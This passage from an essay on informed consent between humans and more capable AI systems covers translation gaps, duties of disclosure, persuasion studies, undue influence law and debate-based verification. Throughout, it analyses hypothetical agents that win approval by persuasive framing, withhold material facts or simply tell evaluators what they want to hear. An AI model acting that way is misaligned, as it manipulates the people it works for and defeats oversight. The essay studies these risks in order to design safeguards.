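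These results are encouraging about secrets, but they are weaker evidence about an ontology gap. The user's gender is an ordinary human concept, and the researchers planted it themselves. Testers also have to know the right answer to mark one wrong. So the experiments show that people can sometimes extract what a model is holding back when they could have put it into words themselves.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the human simulator more directly. The model is trained to answer under oversight of many different qualities, in the hope that it will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want. This might work if the model extrapolates toward the truth, but it might instead extrapolate toward the best judge people can imagine, who would still miss a trick that relies on physics humans don't understand.

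### Whether capable minds share concepts

Translation would be much easier if capable AI systems ended up with roughly the concepts people have. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that they will, because the world is structured so that certain ways of dividing it up are useful to almost any mind that has to predict it. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, who leans toward the hypothesis, thinks differing views of it explain most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

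In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says that if the natural abstraction hypothesis is basically right, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a strong AI's ontology. As he reads Yudkowsky, the AI's concepts will be alien, at least in the places that matter. If so, people could not rely on the AI to follow instructions, because it would have no faithful counterpart for the concepts in them. If it cared about keeping humans around, it might keep things that it classed as human but we would not. Researchers who looked inside it would find rough correlations with human concepts, and these would fail in new situations.

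Wentworth first describes an extreme version in which no faithful translation exists. He then says Yudkowsky actually expects a very long translation, which engineers would have to instill with great precision. He thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right, and that a 99 percent chance of doom is reasonable if he is.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than this portrait. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and most in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", since ease isn't a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. He thinks human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) both depend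 heavily on the thinker in this way. He also guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal. Wentworth doubts this, because he doesn't expect machine learning to do that reliably either.

One commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that an AI that predicts people well will need some representation of their values, including those they only profess, because professed values also affect what people say and do. Another replied that professed values are too incoherent to extend to circumstances nobody has faced. If Bushnaq is right, S could tell W which consequences W would object to, even if S didn't share W's values. But S might use a concept to predict people and never use it in its own plans. An atheist, for example, can predict which acts a believer will call sinful without considering sin when making her own decisions.

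Chess offers some evidence for both sides. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its internal activity. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive its best play. The deeper layers may have drifted toward alien concepts, as Lomasov and colleagues suggest, or they may store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

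This looks more like partial overlap than complete overlap or none. It provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's main worry, because control of the center is a fact about the board, not the player.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a machine's concepts that they lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from the lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

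Then they filtered the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know it, which eliminated 97.6 percent of them. It also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between human grandmasters, which eliminated about a quarter of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles that illustrated some of the surviving concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

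Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right given that only four grandmasters took part. The grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. All four studied AlphaZero's concepts, so we can't compare them with players who spent the same time on other hard puzzles. A puzzle counted as "solved" if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

Still, the puzzles seem to have conveyed something without words. In one, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The advance weakens Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers admit that it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. A person could therefore learn a machine's concept well enough to use it without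 being able to say what it is.

That could eventually help the programmer, who might study fifty of the agent's past deletions until she could predict the next one. She would then understand much better what she was permitting. But the grandmasters are among the strongest players alive, and most of AlphaZero's candidate concepts were never shown to them. Someone who has to approve a plan within days may also not have time to learn new concepts first.

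### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts. One advantage is that people can tell they don't yet know what a new word means. When researchers found a feature inside a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they named it after sentiment, which made it easy to forget that the network's category might differ from ours. The programmer had no reason to ask what the agent meant when it called its records "stale", but she would have had to ask if it had called them "blorn".

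One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words would work just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time you want to mention one. Their reply is good when people and machines need to talk all day, but weaker for a single request for permission, where W might happily read a page of definitions, as people who sign contracts sometimes do. They also reject the idea that larger models will close the gap by themselves. They think superhuman systems will probably widen it, because such systems by definition do things we don't yet know how to do.

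To show how a new word could work, researchers added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One such word stood for the human idea of obeying a length limit. Gemma never met the tested limits until the word was used in its prompt, after which many of its answers did. Another word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from one to nine, it kept saying five or seven, so its chance of hitting the right number was only about 20 percent even after a hundred guesses. The new word raised that chance a great deal.

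They also tried the reverse direction, with a word for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to its "extremely good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 to its "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused as though the request were unsafe. The word thus revealed that refusals tend to score badly by Gemma's standards. But the difference in scores was modest, and anyone could use the word to get higher-scoring answers without knowing what it covers.

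A model might be able to explain the word itself. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an informal experiment in which researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which the paper calls a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects the model's behavior but that people would not have connected with the new one. If S describes its plan in English like this, the description could be sincere, and even accurate by S's standards, and W could still misunderstand what will happen.

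### A plan described by its effects

S may not have to translate its whole plan. Suppose a woman owns a watermill, and an AI system that manages the river asks her permission to change the flow across her land. The system has found a pattern in rain, soil and current that hydrologists have no concept for. It can't explain the pattern to her, but it can tell her how the change would affect things she already cares about.

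Her cellar will flood about once in fifty years instead of once in ten. The trout will be as plentiful as before. The pool where her children swim will be too shallow in August, and the mill wheel will no longer turn at night. She can end the arrangement with a week's notice, but the gravel bank below the weir will wash away in the first winter and won't come back. If she refuses, the river will stay as it is now.

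This gives her most of what she needs to decide. She knows what the system would do to her land, in words that mean the same to both of them, so the description satisfies Millum and Bromwich's minimal account. She also knows the main risk and the alternative, as Dougherty requires. She can weigh a dry cellar against a swimming pool without knowing any hydrology, and she can check some of the answers later by looking at the pool or counting fish.

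She still can't judge whether the pattern is real or will last through a long drought. The list also contains only what the system included or she thought to ask about. The new flow could kill off a mayfly she has never noticed, and although nobody would have lied to her, she might have minded if she had known.

The description also omits how the system produces each effect. Her cellar might stay dry because the water goes into her neighbor's barn. The trout might be plentiful because the system adds hatchery fish every spring. "The trout will be as plentiful as before" would still be true, but she would take it to mean that the wild fish will keep breeding.

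Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a chair. An AI that sees the world as constantly changing fields has no obvious use for the idea of the same chair. If nothing unusual has happened, it should still tell a person that this is the chair they sat in a minute ago. But if someone has swapped the chair for a replica, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The person needs to know whether things look normal for the normal reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* concerns the same distinction, between predictions that the diamond will actually stay in the vault and predictions that it will merely appear to. The system should therefore mention the hatchery to the mill owner.

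Christiano and colleagues ask only for narrow elicitation, meaning correct answers to questions that already make sense to the person and have unambiguous answers. They think this may be enough for safety, because people who stay safe can work out the harder questions later. Permission sometimes requires more. In one of their examples, tiny robots in a man's brain influence which number he picks when someone asks for a random one. Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI's answer that he picked it at random, since the overseer may have no concepts for what really happened. But that answer isn't enough if the AI wants the man's permission to put the robots there. The AI could at least tell him that it wants to put something in his brain that will affect some of his choices in ways it can't explain, and he could then refuse.

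Describing effects doesn't rule out the human simulator either. A simulator could also write the mill owner's list, and it would be right about the swimming pool. She would have more reason to doubt its claims about things she can't see, such as the groundwater under her field.

### Ghosts at the mill

Suppose the mill owner believes that the ghost of her brother, who drowned years ago, is still in the millrace, and she also asks whether the new flow will disturb him. Assuming there are no ghosts, the system can translate her cellar into its own terms, but it has nothing to translate the ghost into.

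If it says "No, it won't disturb him", that is true in a sense but suggests that he is there and at peace. If it says only that ghosts don't exist, that is honest but doesn't tell her what will happen at the millrace. A human simulator would say whatever she would come to believe, which might be that he is upset because the wheel has gone quiet.

The nearest case in Christiano and colleagues is miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Their AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers believe in miasma. Christiano and colleagues regard the right answer as more a question for philosophy than for machine learning, but their intuition is that if ten people catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the overseers use that word for a pattern with something real behind it. If a bioterrorist poisoned the guests, they think the AI should say that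 miasma wasn't the cause, even though the pattern looks the same.

This helps only partly with the ghost. If the mill owner is mistaking the creak of the wheel at night for her brother, the system should tell her that the creaking will stop. The overseers care about miasma because they want to avoid getting sick, and viruses do make them sick. The mill owner, however, doesn't care about the creaking itself. She wants her brother to rest in peace, and she can't learn whether he will from any fact about the wheel. The system can say that it has found no sign of a ghost, that the sounds will stop, and that nobody will enter the building or dig in the millrace. She can then decide whether any of that matters to her, perhaps out of respect for the place where he died.

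Suppose the owner says yes, as long as the plan doesn't disturb the ghost. The system's ontology has no ghost, so by its reasoning even knocking down the mill would meet her condition, but she hasn't permitted that. O'Neill points out that consent doesn't automatically extend to whatever logically follows from it. This applies here even though what follows depends on a fact the owner rejects, that there is no ghost. The system should ask her what she would count as a disturbance and treat her answer as the limit. If she says the wheel must keep turning at night, she has refused the new flow.

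The system must respect that refusal even though it rests on a false belief, just as doctors may not operate on a patient who refuses because of a misunderstanding. Consent that rests on a false belief is harder to assess. She might agree to the new flow because she wrongly thinks her brother would like the quiet. On the minimal account, her consent can still be valid, since she knows what she is permitting on her land and nobody has misled her. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, its validity depends on whether she substantially understands the change, and a false belief that decides her answer counts against that. If the system had misled her by saying that her brother approved, her consent would count for very little on either account.

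## What the stronger party must disclose, and when influence spoils a yes

In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to find out how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The physician who sought consent for most of the injections called them a skin test for immunity or resistance. He said a lump would form within a few days and disappear over a few weeks. He didn't say that the cells were cancerous or that the procedure was an experiment. The researchers thought it didn't matter that the cells were cancerous, since the body would reject any foreign cells, and they feared the word "cancer" would frighten people.

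The patients knew that someone was going to inject cells into them, so on the less demanding accounts they may have understood enough. The more obvious problem is that the researchers withheld information from them. Philosophers give two explanations of why this spoils consent, and neither requires patients to understand everything they should be told.

### Withholding as control

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, object to this because whoever chooses which facts a patient gets to consider controls the decision, much as a robber with a knife controls whether his victim hands over a wallet. The hidden risk spoiled Miguel's consent for the same reason.

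A doctor can't mention every fact, so Bromwich and Millum need to say which ones she owes her patient. They start from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "inducement set", all the true statements that would incline a person for or against a choice if he believed them. The doctor must disclose whatever she knows and has reason to believe is in that set. If she voluntarily withholds or misrepresents any of it, she commits what they call fraudulent disclosure. Unlike legal fraud, this doesn't require bad intent, and she needn't even be trying to get a yes. The Brooklyn researchers may have meant well, but their fear of the word "cancer" shows they expected it to matter to the patients.

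A doctor can also commit fraudulent disclosure without leaving anything out. Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease, is considering joining a study when the investigator tells her that the drug may cause "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart". She is left wondering whether the study is safe. The investigator should have known that she wouldn't understand the phrase. He owed her a fair opportunity to understand, though it would have been up to her to take it.

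A researcher who has never heard of a risk that most specialists know about has failed in her professional duty and wronged the participant, but she hasn't gained control over his decision, so his consent may still be valid. If she avoided reading about the risk, however, she did take control. The same is true of a company that chose not to test its AI agent for some danger so that it would have nothing to report.

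### The duty to put someone in a position to choose

Dougherty reaches a similar requirement by starting with a case that doesn't involve consent, adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and the waste injures a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site. Whether the officials can reply that he chose that route depends partly on what they did beforehand, such as whether they had a good reason to dig and whether they warned people. If they put up a clear sign and he read only the word "Warning", he can't blame them for his ignorance.

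Dougherty generalizes this into the Facilitative Duty Principle. Suppose X has a duty to help Y decide well, and Y makes a choice because X breached that duty. Then X can't use that choice to justify interfering with Y's body, property or anything else Y has authority over. In *Uninformed*, a case loosely based on a 1958 Minnesota lawsuit, a physician removes a patient's prostate without telling him that this will make him sterile. The patient signed the form, but he would not have agreed to become sterile. He can't be held to his signature, because the physician got it by failing to put him in a good enough position to decide.

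The principle also covers some cases where nobody withholds anything. Suppose a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative known to make people think less clearly and worry less about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation because of the drug. The physician meant to relieve the patient's anxiety, but also weakened the patient's ability to choose, and so can't rely on the patient's consent.

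The two accounts disagree about omissions that don't change the patient's decision. Suppose a surgeon has reason to think a scar will bother her patient but doesn't mention it, and he would have agreed anyway. Bromwich and Millum think she has exercised illegitimate control. They leave open how much control it takes to invalidate consent, but they think she acts wrongly either way. Dougherty thinks the patient can complain that she was negligent, but not that he consented because of her silence. Dougherty's account seems better here, since it is odd to say that she controlled a decision she didn't affect. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to work out what the patient would have done.

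### When only one party knows what matters

Both accounts limit the duty to what the stronger party knows or should know. Dougherty's researcher, who gave a radium enema in 1900, had no duty to mention the dangers of radium, but a researcher who gave one in 2000 and knew about them would. So the duty grows with S's knowledge of the plan, and also with S's knowledge of W. Bromwich and Millum imagine a Dr. Singh, who learns at a conference that people in medical research often mistake it for treatment designed for their own benefit. If she goes on explaining studies exactly as before, she fails in her duty to disclose, because knowing how her patients are likely to go wrong gives her a new power over their decisions.

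Most doctors have only a rough idea of what matters to a patient. They mention what people usually want to know, add anything they have noticed about this patient, and ask if he has questions, because he may care about something they haven't thought of. But the mill owner can't ask about a mayfly she has never noticed, so the system that manages her river has to raise such things itself.

The system can't simply tell her everything. The physician F. J. Ingelfinger, whom Bromwich and Millum quote, warned decades ago that an investigator could extract consent by overwhelming a person with information. If the system knows ten thousand facts about the new flow and has room for twenty, which twenty it chooses could determine her answer.

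It follows fairly naturally from both accounts that S should not leave out a fact if S predicts that learning it would change W's answer. A system that predicts people well could apply this rule much more strictly than a surgeon can. S may still withhold some facts to protect other people's privacy. Bromwich and Millum discuss a participant who refuses to support adulterers and asks whether the investigators have been faithful to their partners. The investigators needn't answer, but they must tell him that they are withholding the information, so that he can decide whether to go ahead without it.

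The rule can apply even when S can't explain the fact. Suppose the system predicts that the mill owner would refuse the new flow if she understood a certain effect on the groundwater, but it has no words for that effect. It can still tell her that it expects she would refuse. She can understand this without knowing hydrology, and a system that wanted her agreement would have little reason to make it up. The opposite forecast, that she would agree if she understood, deserves more suspicion because anyone who wanted her agreement could say the same.

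### Choosing the words that work

A system could follow this rule and still control the answer. The core problem in Kumar's *Consent across power differentials* is that a party with enough control over someone can manipulate any sign of that person's wishes, "even inadvertently". The babysitter who knows what the child will say in every setting has to choose a setting, and so she also chooses the answer. Safeguards such as asking twice or waiting a day don't obviously help if she also knows how the child will respond to them.

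It is easy to manipulate someone by accident. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), one reason AI might persuade better than people is that it can produce many candidate replies and select the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. Suppose a company tests several versions of its coding agent and keeps the one whose plans customers approve most often. The company may believe it is selecting for better plans, but it is also selecting for more persuasive descriptions of bad plans, even if every sentence in those descriptions is true.

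Suppose the agent shows the programmer 1,000 plans, half of them good for her and half bad. If it presents them plainly, she accepts 80 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones. If it presents them in a way chosen to win her agreement, she accepts 95 percent of the good plans and 90 percent of the bad ones.

| | Plain presentation | Chosen to win agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans she accepts, out of 500 | 400 | 475 |
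| Bad plans she accepts, out of 500 | 100 | 450 |
| Chance that a plan she accepts is good | 80% | about 51% |
| Chance that a plan she rejects is bad | 80% | about 67% |

Before she answers, a plan is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds that an accepted plan is good equal the ratio of her acceptance rates for good and bad plans. With the plain presentation, that ratio is 80 to 20, or four to one, so her yes is strong evidence that the plan is good. With the other presentation, it is 95 to 90, so her yes is almost worthless as evidence, even though she accepts more of the good plans. Here, her refusals are stronger evidence than her acceptances, but she refuses only 75 plans in 1,000.

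The example doesn't depend on the agent being hostile. If 95 percent of its plans were good, a plan she accepted would very probably be good under either presentation. But people would then be relying on the quality of the agent's plans, and her approval would add very little.

### Bad evidence and invalid consent

A person's yes can be evidence that a plan is good for her, and it can waive her right against the plan. It may do one without the other. If a man lends his car to anyone who asks, his yes is no evidence that lending it is good for him, but his neighbors may still borrow it. Conversely, suppose the agent hides from the programmer that each plan copies her customers' records to another company. Her hunches about plans are still fairly good, and she accepts 80 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones. A plan she accepts is still probably good overall, but she would have objected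 to the copying and hasn't validly consented to it.

So the drop from 80 to 51 percent doesn't by itself show that her consent has become invalid, but the reason for the drop might. Suppose the persuasive presentation never turns a yes into a no. Then 425 of her 925 acceptances, 350 of them for bad plans, happened only because of how the agent described the plans. If the agent had a duty not to choose its words for their effect on her answer, the Facilitative Duty Principle implies that it can't rely on those 425. The other 500 might still be valid, since she would have agreed anyway. Nobody except perhaps the agent can tell which group a given acceptance belongs to.

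It is harder to say whether the agent has that duty. Bromwich and Millum list manipulation, deception and coercion as ways of taking over someone's decision, but their account of disclosure concerns facts that a person withholds, misrepresents or explains badly. An agent that clearly tells the programmer every relevant fact, in the order most likely to get a yes, has arguably done none of these things. Still, if their account rules out controlling a decision by leaving out a risk, it should probably also rule out controlling one through the order in which the risks are presented.

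### How well AI systems persuade

Kumar's babysitter is a thought experiment, but researchers have measured how strongly current AI systems can influence people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

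The researchers tried hard to give the people a chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
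| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterward, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

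The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims shifted attitudes more, and the claims' accuracy made little difference. The amount of false information participants heard had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

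Kumar worries about a somewhat different power, the ability to predict how a particular person will react. A system that persuades by piling up claims doesn't need it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on tailoring messages to individuals. One study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while another, by Hackenburg and others, found only small effects. But persuasion by piling up claims is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix consent by requiring S to disclose more, because an AI that bombards W with relevant facts may be informing W and wearing down W's resistance at the same time.

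Participants in these experiments weren't giving permission for anything, and people might resist more when their own homes or bodies are at stake. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is more reassuring about elections that are months away than about consent, because S may need W's agreement for only a few minutes, and the act may be irreversible by the time W has second thoughts.

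### Whether a warning helps

A natural remedy is to tell people what they are dealing with. Since August 2026, a European Union rule has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults just before the rule took effect. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which was instructed to argue for a policy and hide its goal. One group received no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

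Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label. With the instructions disclosed, they shifted by 6.3 points, so half of the influence remained. The label probably failed because at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI, whereas they couldn't have seen the instructions for themselves. The researchers can't say which part of the disclosure mattered, and they note that the effect might wear off as people get used to such notices.

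Warnings had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then let people choose a book. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4 percent of people using an ordinary search page that put those books near the top, and by 61.2 percent of people using a chatbot told to promote them. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and each of those was labeled "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps shoppers don't much mind that a book is sponsored if it sounds good, whereas voters do mind a hidden campaign. Or perhaps people need to see how a system intends to persuade them. At least some people learned of the sponsorship too late. After the researchers revealed which books were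 sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books.

### Making the stronger party explain

English courts have dealt with a version of this problem for centuries. When a person signs away property to someone who has influence over them, judges may set the transaction aside for "undue influence". The leading modern decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which concerned wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. In the main opinion, Lord Nicholls says that judges look at how someone obtained the signer's consent, and set the transaction aside if that consent can't fairly count as an expression of free will.

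Someone who claims undue influence normally has to prove it, but two facts together will usually shift the burden. The first is that the person trusted the other party with their affairs or was under their influence in some other way. The second is that ordinary motives don't readily explain the transaction. The dominant party must then produce evidence that they didn't abuse their position. The worse the deal was for the weaker party, the better the explanation has to be. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance to pay his debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children won because the father never came to court to explain himself.

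For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law presumes conclusively that one party has influence over the other, but that alone doesn't shift the burden of proof to the stronger party. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it treated every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect. The burden can shift even when no one has behaved badly. According to Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013), a court found no evidence that a daughter had coerced her mother, but still required the daughter to justify transactions the mother had made while depending on her.

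The doctrine suits W and S because W doesn't have to prove how S influenced W, which W may be unable to know. It also doesn't assume that understanding is enough to protect W. Lord Nicholls observes that a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's undue influence. Suppose the programmer had come to trust her agent, and it persuaded her to give it permanent control of the company's bank account. Under a similar rule, her signature would not be enough, and the agent's maker would have to explain how she came to give the agent that control.

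However, shifting the burden helps only if someone can judge the explanation. The father in 1881 would have had to satisfy a judge who understood debts and families about as well as he did. If S can talk almost anyone into almost anything, it might also talk the judge into accepting its explanation. Independent advice has the same weakness if the adviser learns about the plan only from S, so someone has to check S's account or argue against it.

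### Whether all explanation is influence

One might object that if influence made consent invalid, no patient could ever consent to surgery. Explaining a plan to someone influences them, but so does saying nothing, and any list of options has to put one first. Judges accept this point, and Lord Nicholls begins by observing that people constantly try to influence one another's decisions.

The programmer's figures suggest a partial answer. Suppose a clearer explanation leads her to accept 95 percent of the good plans and only 10 percent of the bad ones. The explanation clearly influences her, since it changes her decision on 125 plans out of 1,000. But about 90 percent of the plans she accepts are now good, because the explanation helps her tell good plans from bad. The persuasive presentation changed more of her decisions, mostly for the worse. How well her acceptance works as evidence depends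 on whether the influence varies with the quality of the plan. Its validity probably depends more on whether S chose the influence to help her decide or to get a particular decision. Influence chosen to help her decide usually does vary with the plan's quality, though a sincere explanation can mislead by accident.

This answer is harder to apply when there is no fact about what W wants apart from how S describes the choice. Suppose the mill owner is torn between a dry cellar and a pool where her children can swim. If the system mentions the cellar first, she will say yes, and if it mentions the pool first, she will say no. Both descriptions are complete and accurate, and the system knows which answer each will produce. It could toss a coin to avoid steering her, but then chance would determine what happens to her river.

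The system could instead tell her that her answer depends on the order. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results give some reason to think this would weaken the effect, since people resisted more when they could see how the chatbot was trying to persuade them. She might then look at both lists, think about it overnight and find that she does have a view. If she is still torn and says yes anyway, she may well have waived her right, because people are allowed to settle close decisions on a whim. But the system would be wrong to cite her yes as evidence that the new flow is good for her.

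## Checking claims one could not have worked out oneself

A judge who hears the stronger party's explanation, or the mill owner who reads the system's list of effects, has to check whether it is true. They don't need to be able to come up with the plan themselves, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

### Finding and checking

Suppose someone asks the programmer which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to give 8,051. If she tries the primes in order, she will fail 22 times before she reaches 83. If her agent tells her that the numbers are 83 and 97, she can check the answer with one multiplication, without trusting the agent or knowing how it found them. Nobody knows how to factor the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but a phone can multiply the two primes almost instantly.

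She can check some parts of the agent's twenty-step plan even though she could not have worked them out herself. If the agent says that the monthly report will run in two seconds, she can time it on a copy of the database. If it says that every invoice will keep the same total, she can compare the old and new totals with a short script.

She can't do the same with a claim that the database will still be easy to change in five years, because that depends on what her company does in the meantime, and nothing she could look at today would settle it. Rare failures are also hard to check. If each run of step fourteen had a one in a hundred chance of losing invoices, she would still have about a 37 percent chance of running it a hundred times on copies without losing any. A hundred clean runs would therefore do little to confirm the agent's figure of one in a thousand. Similarly, the mill owner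 would have to watch her cellar for centuries to confirm that it floods once in fifty years.

### Small checks that add up

A person who cannot check a large claim all at once may be able to check pieces of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such checks justify accepting a claim that a language model supports with an argument the user could not have produced. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter what the model says.

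In one example, a conference organizer wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random will find the problem only one time in 200. She would need about 600 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it, so she might as well check all 200 requirements. Other tasks allow much better checks. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. In Freivalds' check, a person adds up a random selection of the answer's columns and compares the result with one she can quickly work out from the original tables. A wrong answer fails at least half the time, so it passes five such checks at most one time in 32.

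People also make mistakes when they check. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time and rejects the schedule as soon as one fails, she will accept a perfect schedule after twenty checks only about two thirds of the time. More checks help her catch false claims but also make her reject more true ones. The theory also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, which excludes many of the things people most want to know about a plan.

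### Two systems and a judge

Most claims in a plan have no test like Freivalds'. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to find where a person should look.

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win it. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train systems, which could afterwards answer questions without debating. But someone who has to approve a plan could also ask for a debate about it before deciding.

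One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the first system claims there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count them. The rival objects, so the first system has to say how many of them are below 500,000. Whatever it answers, its count must be wrong for at least one half of the range. The rival names a half with a wrong count, the first system splits that half in two, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that one number is prime.

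Debates about ordinary matters would work similarly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its rival says one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the rival disputes one step, which calls a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the rival replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

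This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer.

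### What perfect play could settle

Irving and colleagues explore how far debate could go in principle by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single system gives H an answer to check, such as 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, H can confirm answers to the questions in a class called NP. With enough rounds of debate, H can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in versions of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

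In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means the first system can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ its rival makes, the first system can answer with a statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts.

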